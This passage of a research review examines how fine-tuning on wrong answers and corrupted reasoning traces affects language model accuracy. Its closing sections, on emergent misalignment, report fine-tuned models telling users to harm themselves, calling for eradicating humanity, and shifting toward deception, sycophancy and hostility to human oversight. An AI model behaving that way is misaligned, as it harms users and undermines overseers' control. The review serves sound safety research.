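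This may explain why the paper contains two opposite conclusions. Ouyang and colleagues write in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results they write that the same amounts have "insignificant effects". The first statement fits the results for excellent answers if one ignores the missing control, and the second fits the results for poor and dangerous answers. Ouyang and colleagues also write that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold with 10–25% incorrect data, but the counts for finance, health and law contain a single dangerous answer at those levels. The claim would make more sense if it referred to 10–25% *correct* data.

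The untrained model's high scores also limit the experiment. Between 96% and 100% of its answers were at least acceptable, including all 97 rated answers in finance, so training could hardly have raised that share. There was much room for improvement only from good to excellent, and that distinction is probably the most sensitive to the judge's taste.

At intermediate shares of wrong training answers, subtle errors produced fewer bad answers than obvious ones. For finance, with 75% of the training answers wrong, subtle errors led to 6% bad answers and obvious errors to 58%. The model may have learned less from subtle errors, or the judge, which had to spot the mistakes itself, may have missed more of the subtle ones. Running the judge on the training answers, whose labels are already known, would show how often it misses subtle errors.

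The claim of a threshold at 50% correct data needs similar caution. There are no measurements between 50% and 75% wrong, and the curve for code rises gradually. Ouyang and colleagues also generated the test answers with greedy decoding (temperature 0), so we would expect a sharp bend even if the model's probabilities shifted gradually towards bad advice. Sampling several answers to each question would show whether the shift begins earlier.

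Ouyang and colleagues took the right and wrong examples from separate pools, so the questions may have changed along with the share of errors. The source of the labels is also unclear, since one part of the paper says they came from three experts and another says OpenAI provided them. Every condition was trained with three seeds, but the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. The "Alignment %" column in the appendix is unreliable because it shows zero in most rows where no answer was poor or dangerous. Plotting it as printed would make finance performance appear to drop to zero as the data got cleaner.

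There is fairly strong evidence that gpt-4o gives many bad answers about a subject when three-quarters or more of the fine-tuning answers about that subject are obviously wrong. The model may only be giving the kind of answers it was trained to give, and the researchers didn't test its accuracy on anything unrelated, such as mathematics.

### Errors that nobody put there

Researchers who set the share of wrong answers themselves usually choose shares far higher than those that occur in practice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, report that when GPT-5.1 wrote training solutions for smaller models, the final answer was wrong in 1.6% of solutions for a set of science questions, 5.0% for GSM8K, 11.7% for AQUA (multiple-choice algebra), 19.3% for StrategyQA (commonsense questions) and 25.2% for MATH.

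Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 1.7B were trained on all 10,000 AQUA solutions, and again on the 8,827 left after the wrong ones were removed. Each accuracy below is the mean of ten runs.

| | All solutions | Wrong ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA, Llama | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| AQUA, Qwen | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| MATH, Llama | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| MATH, Qwen | 59.7% | 60.4% |

For Llama on AQUA, removing the errors seems to have lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, about 2.1 standard errors if we count only the variation between runs. But all ten runs used seed 42 and differed only through small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. When Yang and colleagues trained on the filtered data with ten other seeds, Llama's mean accuracy rose from 65.8% to 68.4%, a larger change than the apparent effect of filtering. They didn't report results for the unfiltered data with those seeds. Compared with the old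 unfiltered mean, the new filtered mean is 0.8 points higher, so filtering appears to help.

The AQUA test has only 254 questions, so 1.8 points is four or five questions. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, sampling error from the choice of questions alone gives an interval of about 4 points either side, however many runs there are. MATH is more informative because it has 5,000 test questions and more than twice the rate of errors. Qwen gained 0.7 points from filtering and Llama 0.1. At the same switching rate, both gains are within the range expected from the choice of questions, and any net effect of filtering is probably below 2 points.

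That result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the errors, because filtering also removed a quarter of the MATH examples. These probably included many of the hardest, and losing them could have offset a benefit from cleaner data. Some of the removed solutions may also have been correct. Many MATH answers are expressions such as 3√2, but the published prompts required GPT-5.1 to give a number, so a correct solution could fail to match the answer key.

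Small effects at these doses would be consistent with Cho's curves, where 25% false answers lowered LLaMA 2's scores by an average of 1.2 points. If the curve is roughly straight at the low end, 10% would lower them by about half a point. By Miller's formula, detecting a loss that small takes around 31,000 questions if a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, even with no variation between training runs. A study with a few hundred questions will therefore usually find no effect from 10% wrong answers, even if there is a loss of this size.

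A better experiment on natural errors would use the same 10,000 questions in both arms, but in one arm it would replace the 1,173 wrong AQUA solutions with correct ones from further attempts by GPT-5.1. The researchers could drop any question that GPT-5.1 never answers correctly from both arms. This dose-response experiment would have only two points, 0% and a little under 12% wrong answers, but the higher one is a share that people actually train on.

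## Experiments that train on wrong reasoning

When GPT-5.1 got a MATH problem wrong, it still wrote a full reasoning trace. A filter that checks only the final answer discards the whole trace, even though much of it may be sound. Chandra and colleagues give an example that Gemma-2-27B wrote for a GSM8K problem. Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, one bag tears, and half of its sugar falls out. The model correctly works out that each bag holds 6 kilos and that the torn bag loses 3 and keeps 3. It then counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the other three bags, and answers 12 instead of 21.

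A model trained on this trace would learn a sound method from three of its four steps and a mistake from the other. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models. Six of the traces from Gemma-2-27B and seven from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had only minor problems, and the rest were wrong throughout. With only ten traces, the true share for Gemma could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, but the sample is enough to show that a wrong answer is a poor guide to how many of the steps are wrong.

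### Errors written in by a program

Misra and colleagues write the errors themselves so that they can control the steps and the final answer separately. They collected 601 wrong solutions from an early version of their model, read thirty of them to draw up a list of six error types, and sorted all 601 by hand. About 94% fitted at least one type. A program then inserted one error of a chosen type into a human-written GSM8K solution and recalculated everything that depended on it. This worked for 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions. The others skip steps, which breaks the chain of numbers that the program follows.

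The problem about the class of 18 students has two correct steps, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. These are its six corrupted versions:

| Error type | First equation | Second equation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
| Hallucinated number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
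| Wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

For the added step, the program turns 6 × 2 into 6 × 2 × 6, which gives 72 instead of 12. It carries the 72 into the second equation, 72 × 3/2 = 108, and writes 108 as the final answer. The words around the numbers stay the same, so the trace still follows the right plan of finding the number of brown-eyed students first and then scaling it up to the whole class. The arithmetic is right in every version except the first.

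Misra and colleagues trained a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each of 361 data sets. One data set was clean. The other 360 covered every combination of the six errors, two positions for the error (the first or last equation), three ways to be wrong (the steps, the answer, or both), and ten shares of corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose, from 43.61% with clean data to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. Misra and colleagues report no repeated seeds, but each average covers 36 separately trained models. If one run typically varied by 2 points, the average of 36 would have a standard error of a third of a point. The clean figure is less certain because it comes from a single run, but variation between training runs could not plausibly explain a 30-point gap.

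These scores are pass@2, but the quoted starting score of 21.99% is pass@1, so they can't be compared directly. If the starting model had the same chance of solving every problem, a second attempt would raise its score to 1 − (1 − 0.2199)² = 39.1%. If it always solved some problems and never solved the others, a second attempt wouldn't help at all. Its pass@2 score is therefore between 21.99% and 39.1%. This means training on clean data raised accuracy by 4.5 to 21.6 points, and training on fully corrupted data lowered it by 8.2 to 25.3 points on average. The directions of these changes are certain as long as the starting model was tested with the same prompt and the same strict scoring program as the others.

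### Right steps with a wrong final answer

Training on correct steps followed by a wrong final answer lowered accuracy most. Wrong steps with a matching wrong answer lowered it less, and wrong steps with the right answer added at the end lowered it least.

This order makes sense because the scoring program reads only the number after the answer marker. A model trained on wrong steps and a matching wrong answer still learns to copy its last result into the answer line, so it scores a point if it works a new problem correctly. A model trained on correct steps with a wrong answer learns not to copy the result, so it gets no point even when its steps are correct. In the third combination, the final number also contradicts the steps, but it is the correct answer to the question.

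The worst of the 360 corrupted data sets lowered accuracy by 43.57 points, to 0.04%. That is about half of one problem out of 1,319, which is possible because the researchers estimate pass@2 from more than two answers per problem. They don't name the data set, but going by their rankings, it is most likely one in which every example has correct steps and a wrong answer. If all twelve data sets of that kind scored near zero, the other 24 fully corrupted ones would have averaged about 21%.

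Such a near-zero score would be poor evidence that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. Misra and colleagues could check by scoring the result of the last equation instead of the answer line. If the equations were still right, the model would have lost very little beyond its tendency to report the result it computed.

Errors in the first equation did more damage than errors in the last. An early error passes a false value to every later step that uses it.

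Accuracy fell as the share of any of the six error types rose, but it fell more slowly with hallucinated numbers than with the others. The program draws these numbers at random between 1 and 1,000, so the model has no false rule to learn. When half the examples contain such an error, the number given in the problem remains far more probable than any particular random one. By contrast, a model can learn to swap multiplication for division and apply that rule to new problems. Randomness can't be the full explanation, because the calculation errors are random too, and Misra and colleagues don't report that those errors lowered accuracy less.

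The researchers also trained models on tiny data sets of 8 to 256 sums, which were either correct, such as 26 + 760 = 786, or nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Models trained on the nonsense sums scored up to 16.5 points lower on GSM8K than those trained on the correct ones. Neither version contains a worked word problem, so this loss can't come from replacing useful solutions with bad ones. The nonsense sums themselves must have done harm, perhaps by teaching the model that the number after an equals sign needn't follow from what comes before it.

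### Mistakes that models make on their own

Other researchers trained on traces that happened to end in a wrong answer and found that accuracy rose. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that checks its work and backtracks before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct once on 4,618 traces with correct answers and, separately, on about as many with wrong ones. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 66.3% after the correct traces and 63.1% after the wrong ones. The starting model averaged 54.2% according to the paper's text and the four scores in its table, although the table lists the average as 56.7%. Using the 54.2% figure, training on wrong answers raised accuracy by 8.9 points, 3.2 points less than training on correct ones.

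Most of that 3.2-point loss comes from AIME 2024, where the two models scored 40% and 30%, a difference of three problems. On MATH, which has 500 problems, the gap was only 0.6 points.

A weak model can write the traces. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained three students on traces from smaller teachers that had already learned to reason at length. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

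| Student | Untrained | Wrong answers only | All traces | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Training on wrong-answer traces raised the scores of all three students by 13 to 17 points, but each still scored 3 to 7 points below its correct-answer control. According to the paper's text, the 7B student did better with wrong-answer traces than with all traces, but in the table it did worse.

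Some of the gain over the untrained model probably comes from learning the answer format. Before training, the 7B student scored 14% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. On MATH, where the starting score is more believable, the student went from 60.2% to 70.2% when trained on wrong-answer traces and to 79.0% when trained on correct ones. The comparison between wrong and correct traces is also imperfect, because the teacher answered each problem only once and its wrong answers would tend to come from the harder problems.

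However, a teacher can be too weak for its unfiltered traces to help. The same student fell from 60.2% to 52.0% when trained on unfiltered traces from a model of 0.5 billion parameters, which solves only 32% of MATH problems. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the traces in which this teacher was right, the student rose to 69.2%. The errors, or the poor reasoning that came with them, therefore turned a gain of 9 points into a loss of 8.

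Chandra and colleagues also report gains from training on wrong-answer traces, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the starting model is tested. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 4% of GSM8K problems when given only the question and 39% when the prompt also contained four solved examples. After training on wrong-answer traces, it solved 59%, a gain of 55 points over the first score and 20 over the second. The 20-point gain is the better estimate of how much training improved the model's reasoning, because solved examples already show a pretrained model what kind of output to produce.

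They repeated one comparison with five seeds. Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2% on MATH after training on human-written solutions, 18.3% after wrong-answer traces and 22.3% after correct traces from the same model. The standard deviations were between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so training variance can't explain either gap. The error from sampling test problems is larger. If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong from one model to another, the interval around the difference in their scores on 500 problems is about 2.8 points either side. The 4-point advantage of correct traces over wrong ones is outside that range, but the 2.1-point advantage of wrong traces over human solutions isn't.

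Correctness mattered most on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Three models reached best scores of 16%, 21% and 18% after training on wrong traces, compared with 36%, 38% and 34% after training on correct ones. Before this training, the models scored 6%, 16% and 9% with four solved examples in the prompt. Wrong traces can still help because many of them are valid arithmetic that reaches the wrong number. In one trace, the target is 57 and the model answers 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31 and would be correct if that were the target. Such an example can teach the rules and the layout of an answer, but not how to reach the target.

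### A case where wrong answers beat right ones

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Learning from Mistakes*, that wrong-answer traces can be better training data than correct ones. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, built equal-sized sets of right and wrong traces, and trained five models on each set. The two sets gave similar results on mathematics. The largest gap in average score was 4.5 points in favour of correct traces, for Qwen2.5-14B, and it comes mostly from five problems on AMC, a competition set with only 40. In other subjects, tested with MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard, the models trained on wrong-answer traces scored 12 points higher on average than those trained on correct traces.

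Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of mistakes. They argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so a model soon fits them and learns shortcuts that work only in mathematics, while mistakes take many forms and are harder to fit. As evidence, they show that training loss fell more slowly on wrong-answer traces and that models trained on those traces gave more varied outputs.

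The errors may not have been responsible. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assign each wrong trace to an error category, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%) under "Evaluation System". If the category refers to faulty marking, as its name suggests, many of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training on MMLU questions and testing on mathematics. Only 23% of those wrong traces fell under "Evaluation System", so more of them were presumably real mistakes. This time the four Qwen models scored 2.3 to 5.0 points lower on general questions after training on wrong traces than on correct ones. On mathematics, the two smaller Qwen models scored 3.0 and 3.6 points higher after wrong traces, but four AMC problems account for most of each lead. The two larger ones did no better after wrong traces. Llama-3.1-8B, however,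 did better after wrong traces in both subjects.

The advantage after mathematics training is also uneven. For the four Qwen models, it was 14 to 21 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1 to 3 points on HeadQA, another multiple-choice test, which covers health care. A general improvement in reasoning should raise scores on both. This difference between the tests could come from how the models present their answers, and counting the unreadable answers on MMLU-Pro would help check this. Llama scored only 0.47% on MMLU-Pro before training, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so unreadable answers were clearly common at that point.

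### When most of the steps are false

A trace with a wrong answer can contain a single error or be complete nonsense. Chandra and colleagues tested the nonsense kind by asking Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions with invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the solver must find how many lemons make 4 gallons, which is 3. The flawed solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, multiplies by 4, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26.

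They mixed these solutions with correct ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. Its best scores on MATH were:

| Training traces | Best accuracy | Loss at start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
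| Human-written solutions | 17% | 0.86 |

The second and sixth rows are the most informative comparison. Both data sets consist entirely of wrong answers by the same writer to problems from the same collection, but the model scored 11 points lower after training on the flawed steps. The starting losses are nearly equal, so the gap is probably not due to one set being less familiar to the model. The writer was told to solve the problems in one case and to get them wrong in the other, but a difference of 55 problems out of 500 is still strong evidence that the steps matter even when the final answers in both sets are wrong.

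The starting model scored 12% without examples in the prompt and 17% with four. Training on completely flawed solutions lowered its score below both figures, while training on ordinary mistakes raised it above both.

In one experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues replaced a share of the digits in long, correct traces with random ones. The model averaged 64.2% with half the digits replaced, 62.0% with 70% replaced, and 2.7% with all replaced.

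Much of this apparent tolerance and sudden collapse may be the threshold effect already described for multiple-choice data, with ten options instead of four. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so with 70% of the digits replaced, 37% are still right, and each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. The right digit loses its lead only when every digit is random. This calculation leaves out the damage to earlier digits, on which each later step depends, so the real traces were harder to learn from than it implies.

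In other experiments, Li and colleagues changed the steps in the thinking part of each trace but not the written solution at the end, so every final answer was still right. Average accuracy was 56.1% when they shuffled all the steps, 49.5% when they deleted them and 44.5% when they made the maximum number of insertions. The starting model scored 54.2%, which is 4.7 and 9.7 points above the last two scores. On these long traces, disordered reasoning could reduce accuracy even when the final answer was right, while a wrong answer after orderly reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

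That seems to contradict Misra and colleagues, who found that a wrong final answer did more harm than wrong steps. But the wrong answers in the QwQ traces followed from the reasoning before them, whereas the most harmful data in the GSM8K experiment had answers that contradicted correct reasoning. In both experiments, some of the worst results came from training on traces in which one part didn't follow from the part before. Coherent traces can also do harm, since Misra and colleagues found a large loss when a wrong answer followed from wrong steps.

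### A collapse on reading comprehension

The largest loss from naturally occurring errors is in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, a study of social bias. Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) tested whether teaching a model to reason about ordinary texts would make it rely less on stereotypes. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write traces for SQuAD-v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which the text doesn't answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different selections of these traces and tested it on BBQ, which asks about people of different ages, religions and nationalities. The text gives the answer in half of BBQ's formats, and when it doesn't, the model should decline to choose.

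On questions about nationality, the starting model scored 42.1%. It scored 86.5% after training on correct-answer traces, 69.8% after training on all traces, and 14.4% after training on wrong-answer traces alone. The results for age and religion were similar.

The breakdown by question type makes the collapse look stranger:

| | Text doesn't give the answer | Text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
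| Age, starting model | 15.8% | 77.8% |
| Age, wrong-answer traces | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Religion, starting model | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Religion, wrong-answer traces | 11.2% | 15.7% |
| Nationality, starting model | 15.3% | 68.8% |
| Nationality, wrong-answer traces | 13.7% | 15.0% |

Nearly all of the loss is on questions that the text answers. Scores hardly changed on the questions designed to expose a reliance on stereotypes, although Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning introduces harmful biases.

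Random choice doesn't explain these scores either. Each BBQ text describes two people. A model that declined to choose 15% of the time and otherwise picked one of them at random would score 15% on the first type of question and about 42% on the second, but the actual score on the second was about 16%. So the model must have picked the wrong person far more often than the right one, or given many answers that the scoring program couldn't use. The program looks for the answer between two markers, so a model that omitted them could fail on both types of question. Counting the missing markers would show which explanation is right.

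A shortage of training data is unlikely to have caused the fall. The model scored 83.0% on the age questions when trained on only a fifth of the correct traces, compared with 84.5% when trained on all of them. The wrong-answer traces also probably include some answers that were right in substance, because the filter required an exact match with the answer key. This makes it harder to attribute such a large fall to false reasoning alone.

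### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main results, in percent. Gemma's starting scores use four solved examples in the prompt, and Misra and colleagues' figures are pass@2.

| Study, model and test | Starting model | Wrong-answer traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| The same, completely flawed steps | 17 | 8 | 23 |
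| Chandra and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five tests | 30.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, four tests | 54.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, general questions | 44.5 | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| Misra and colleagues, OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 22.0 to 39.1 | 13.8 | 43.6 |
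| Kabra and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ nationality | 42.1 | 14.4 | 86.5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which model is used for comparison. Models trained on wrong-answer traces do better than the starting model in six of the nine rows, but worse than models trained on correct traces in seven. Papers may therefore have found the same thing even if one reports that wrong answers help and another that they hurt. Wrong answers have a clear advantage over correct ones only in Tian and colleagues' result on general questions, where the labels are doubtful.

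The reference can't explain the three rows in which accuracy fell below the starting score. In two of them, the researchers deliberately introduced the errors. Injected errors aren't always more harmful, though, since Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits with little loss of accuracy. I think the origin of the errors matters less than how much of the trace is false and whether the errors follow a rule. The amount of false content would explain the gap between ordinary mistakes and invented formulas. As for rules, each data set of Misra and colleagues contains a single type of error in a fixed position, so a model can learn that error as a method. Random digits contain no method to learn, and natural mistakes are more varied. Nobody has yet varied these two features separately in one experiment.

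Who wrote the traces particularly affects how the fine-tuned model compares with the starting model. Misra and colleagues edited human-written solutions, while the studies that found gains used text written by models. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase correct human solutions to MATH problems, which raised Gemma-2-9B's best score from 30% with the originals to 37%. Model-written traces with wrong answers gave 32%, so rewording the correct solutions made a larger difference than replacing them with wrong ones. But using a capable writer doesn't always produce a gain, as the collapse on BBQ shows.

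Models that start with low scores improve more easily, especially when they score low partly because the answer format is unfamiliar. This applies to several of the raw models above, but not to OLMo-2-1B, which started low and still lost accuracy, or to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started at 84.8% on MATH and gained mainly on harder problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a clearer case of a model with little to gain. It solved 53% of MATH problems before training. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 49% after training on wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B and 48% after training on correct ones, so the drop had little to do with the errors.

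## Capability checks in studies of emergent misalignment

Researchers who study emergent misalignment also fine-tune models on wrong answers, but they care mainly about how the models behave afterwards. Domingues and colleagues recount that the effect got its name when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Other groups have since produced similar results using incorrect advice on many subjects. Capability loss matters to these researchers mainly because it could instead explain the bad answers.

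### How a mistake can count as misalignment

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately. For four of them, another language model compares each answer with a reference. These four are hallucination, deception, discrimination and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. A model that has lost a fact and guesses gets the same hallucination score as one that could give the correct answer but invents another. In one sycophancy test, a user insists on a wrong answer, and a model that can no longer produce the right one may agree for that reason. The deception prompts push the model to deny something it has been told is true, and a model that has become worse at following instructions could lose track of what it was told.

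The other four behaviours are dangerous content, abuse, hostility to human oversight, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For all four, a refusal counts as a good answer. Lost competence is a less obvious explanation for bad scores on dangerous content, because the worst score goes to instructions that someone could act on, and a less capable model would write less usable instructions. But fine-tuning can also undo some of the training that taught the model to refuse.

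EMERGE measures each change relative to the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (bad-answer rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model gives bad answers to 30% of the questions before training and 37% after, the hallucination shift is 0.07/0.70 = 0.10. This is also the net share of its good answers that the model lost, 7 out of every 70. So if the only effect of training were that the model could no longer recall a tenth of the facts it could recall before, its hallucination shift would be 0.10.

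### What a coherence cut-off removes

The usual safeguard is to have the judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Researchers leave out answers with lower coherence scores, which removes gibberish.

Filtering responses by coherence doesn't remove fluent mistakes. On EMERGE's coherence scale, 0 means that the text isn't valid English, 50 means that it seems confused or rambling, and 100 means that the model clearly understood the prompt and gave a coherent response. The scale doesn't measure whether the response is true. Cho's LLaMA model gave a clear answer that named the Sun as humans' home planet, and that answer would probably have passed the filter.

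A stricter cut-off wouldn't solve this, since a fluent mistake can score 100. Domingues and colleagues tried coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 with five alignment cut-offs, and the ranking of their models hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact thresholds, but we can't tell from it how many of the remaining bad answers are honest mistakes.

### Eight models and thirteen data sets

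Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA, once on each of thirteen data sets. Eight contain wrong answers or bad advice on a subject such as law, medicine or mathematics. The other five contain insecure code, malicious replies, invented facts, political opinions and flattery. For twelve of the sets, the researchers also trained controls on good answers to the same prompts. They left out test questions on the trained subject so that a model trained to give bad medical advice wouldn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving it.

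The researchers measured capability on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, and averaged the changes in the three scores. The table shows each model's average over the thirteen data sets. The second and third columns are in percentage points, and the last column is the average shift over the behaviours tested.

| Model | Capability | Share of coherent answers | Misalignment shift |
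|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.001 |

Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B both lose more than 5 points of capability, the threshold for a possible confound. Ministral also has by far the largest misalignment shift, and Domingues and colleagues accept that lost capability may explain part of that shift.

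We can roughly estimate how much of Ministral's hallucination shift might have come from forgetting. If Ministral averaged 80% on the three benchmarks before training, its loss of 6.7 points would be about 8% of its right answers. Forgetting facts at the same rate would account for a shift of about 0.08, out of the 0.73 observed. This estimate would be too low if the benchmarks miss losses that appear in open-ended answers.

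The two smaller Gemma models had almost identical misalignment shifts, although one lost 5.9 points of capability and the other gained 1.3. Qwen3-8B's rate of hostility to human oversight was close to zero before training and shifted by 0.235, which forgotten facts can't easily explain because the model gained a point of capability.

The Qwen3-8B results also show that coherence is a poor substitute for a capability test. The model's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points while its benchmark average rose slightly. Its misalignment shift was therefore measured only on the answers that were still coherent, which may not be representative. The Qwen3.8-27B results are weak evidence either way, because almost nothing about the model changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had less effect on this model because its unusual architecture left much of the network untouched.

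They also checked whether the fine-tuned models that lost more capability had larger shifts. The correlation between the change in capability and the shift in score was −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. Negative correlations would be expected if lost capability were inflating the scores, but even −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the shifts. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because errors in measuring capability weaken a correlation. For a single fine-tuned model, the average change on these 900 questions has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 4 points if between a tenth and a quarter of the answers switch between right and wrong.

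Deception had the largest average shift of the eight behaviours, 0.43, but it is also one of the hardest to judge. The two judges' agreement with human labels on deception was 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These figures are imprecise because they come from about 22 responses labelled by one person, but they still leave considerable doubt about whether the judges can recognise deception reliably.

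### What the averages hide

The results for each data set, averaged over the eight models, look quite different from the overall figures. Scores in parentheses are on a subject that the training data covered, so the average in the last column excludes them.

| Training data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval | Average counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 | −5.5 |
| Science | (−1.9) | −3.7 | −3.6 | −3.7 |
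| Finance | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Malicious replies | (−4.1) | −6.1 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| Education | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Careers | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Medicine | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Cars | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Political opinions | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 | (−22.6) | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Invented facts | (−0.2) | (+1.5) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
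| Flattery | (−0.3) | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

Training on incorrect mathematics lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points, or about 45 questions out of 200 for each model. This is the largest loss in the study, but the data set appears in the headline figures as a gain of 0.2 points because they exclude GSM8K. With GSM8K included, the average change for the mathematics set is −7.4 points, well past the 5-point limit. Excluding GSM8K makes sense for testing whether general incompetence explains misalignment on other subjects, but it means the headline figures can't be used as evidence that training on wrong answers does little harm to capability.

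The mathematics set also shows that a large loss of accuracy needn't produce the usual signs of emergent misalignment. After training on it, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions that most studies use. They did have a deception shift of 0.31, but this is harder to interpret because a model trained to give false answers might contradict a fact in its prompt out of habit.

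Domingues and colleagues define the 5-point limit for individual fine-tuned models, but they report only averages over models or over data sets. Even by the paper's own method, the set of bad legal advice exceeds the limit, with an average loss of 5.5 points. The 10.6-point drop on ARC-Challenge could be a moderate loss in all eight models, or a loss of 42 points in two of them and none in the rest. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B's mean loss of 1.7 points over data sets could in principle be a loss of 22 points after one kind of training and no change after the other twelve. Publishing the 104 separate changes would show where capability loss might explain the misalignment results.

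The GSM8K results also seem to depend on who wrote the training data. One group of researchers wrote the six sets on cars, careers, education, finance, law and science, and training on each lowered scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points. Another group wrote the sets on medicine, political opinions, invented facts and flattery, and training on each raised scores by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The second group's malicious replies are an exception, since they lowered scores by 6.1 points. The pattern still suggests that the style of the training answers matters, apart from whether they are wrong. One possible cause is the 320-token limit on GSM8K answers, which may cut off solutions before the final answer if fine-tuning makes them longer. Counting the truncated solutions would test this.

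### Capability in the controls

Domingues and colleagues also measured capability in their controls, where it rose by 0.14 points on average. In the models trained on bad data, it fell by 1.36 points. The decomposition from the section on control data therefore gives a fine-tuning effect of +0.14 and an error effect of −1.50.

So on average, the small loss seems to come from the content of the bad answers. But the paper gives only this overall mean for the controls, without separate figures for each model or data set, so we can't tell why Ministral lost 6.7 points. Its controls could have lost just as much if the other seven models' controls gained an average of 1.1 points.

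Ministral may be unusually sensitive to fine-tuning. After training on secure code, which contains nothing harmful, it had a misalignment shift of 0.275. No other control in the study had a shift above 0.090. Secure code is the control whose prompts didn't match its counterpart's, but the other seven models had the same mismatch.

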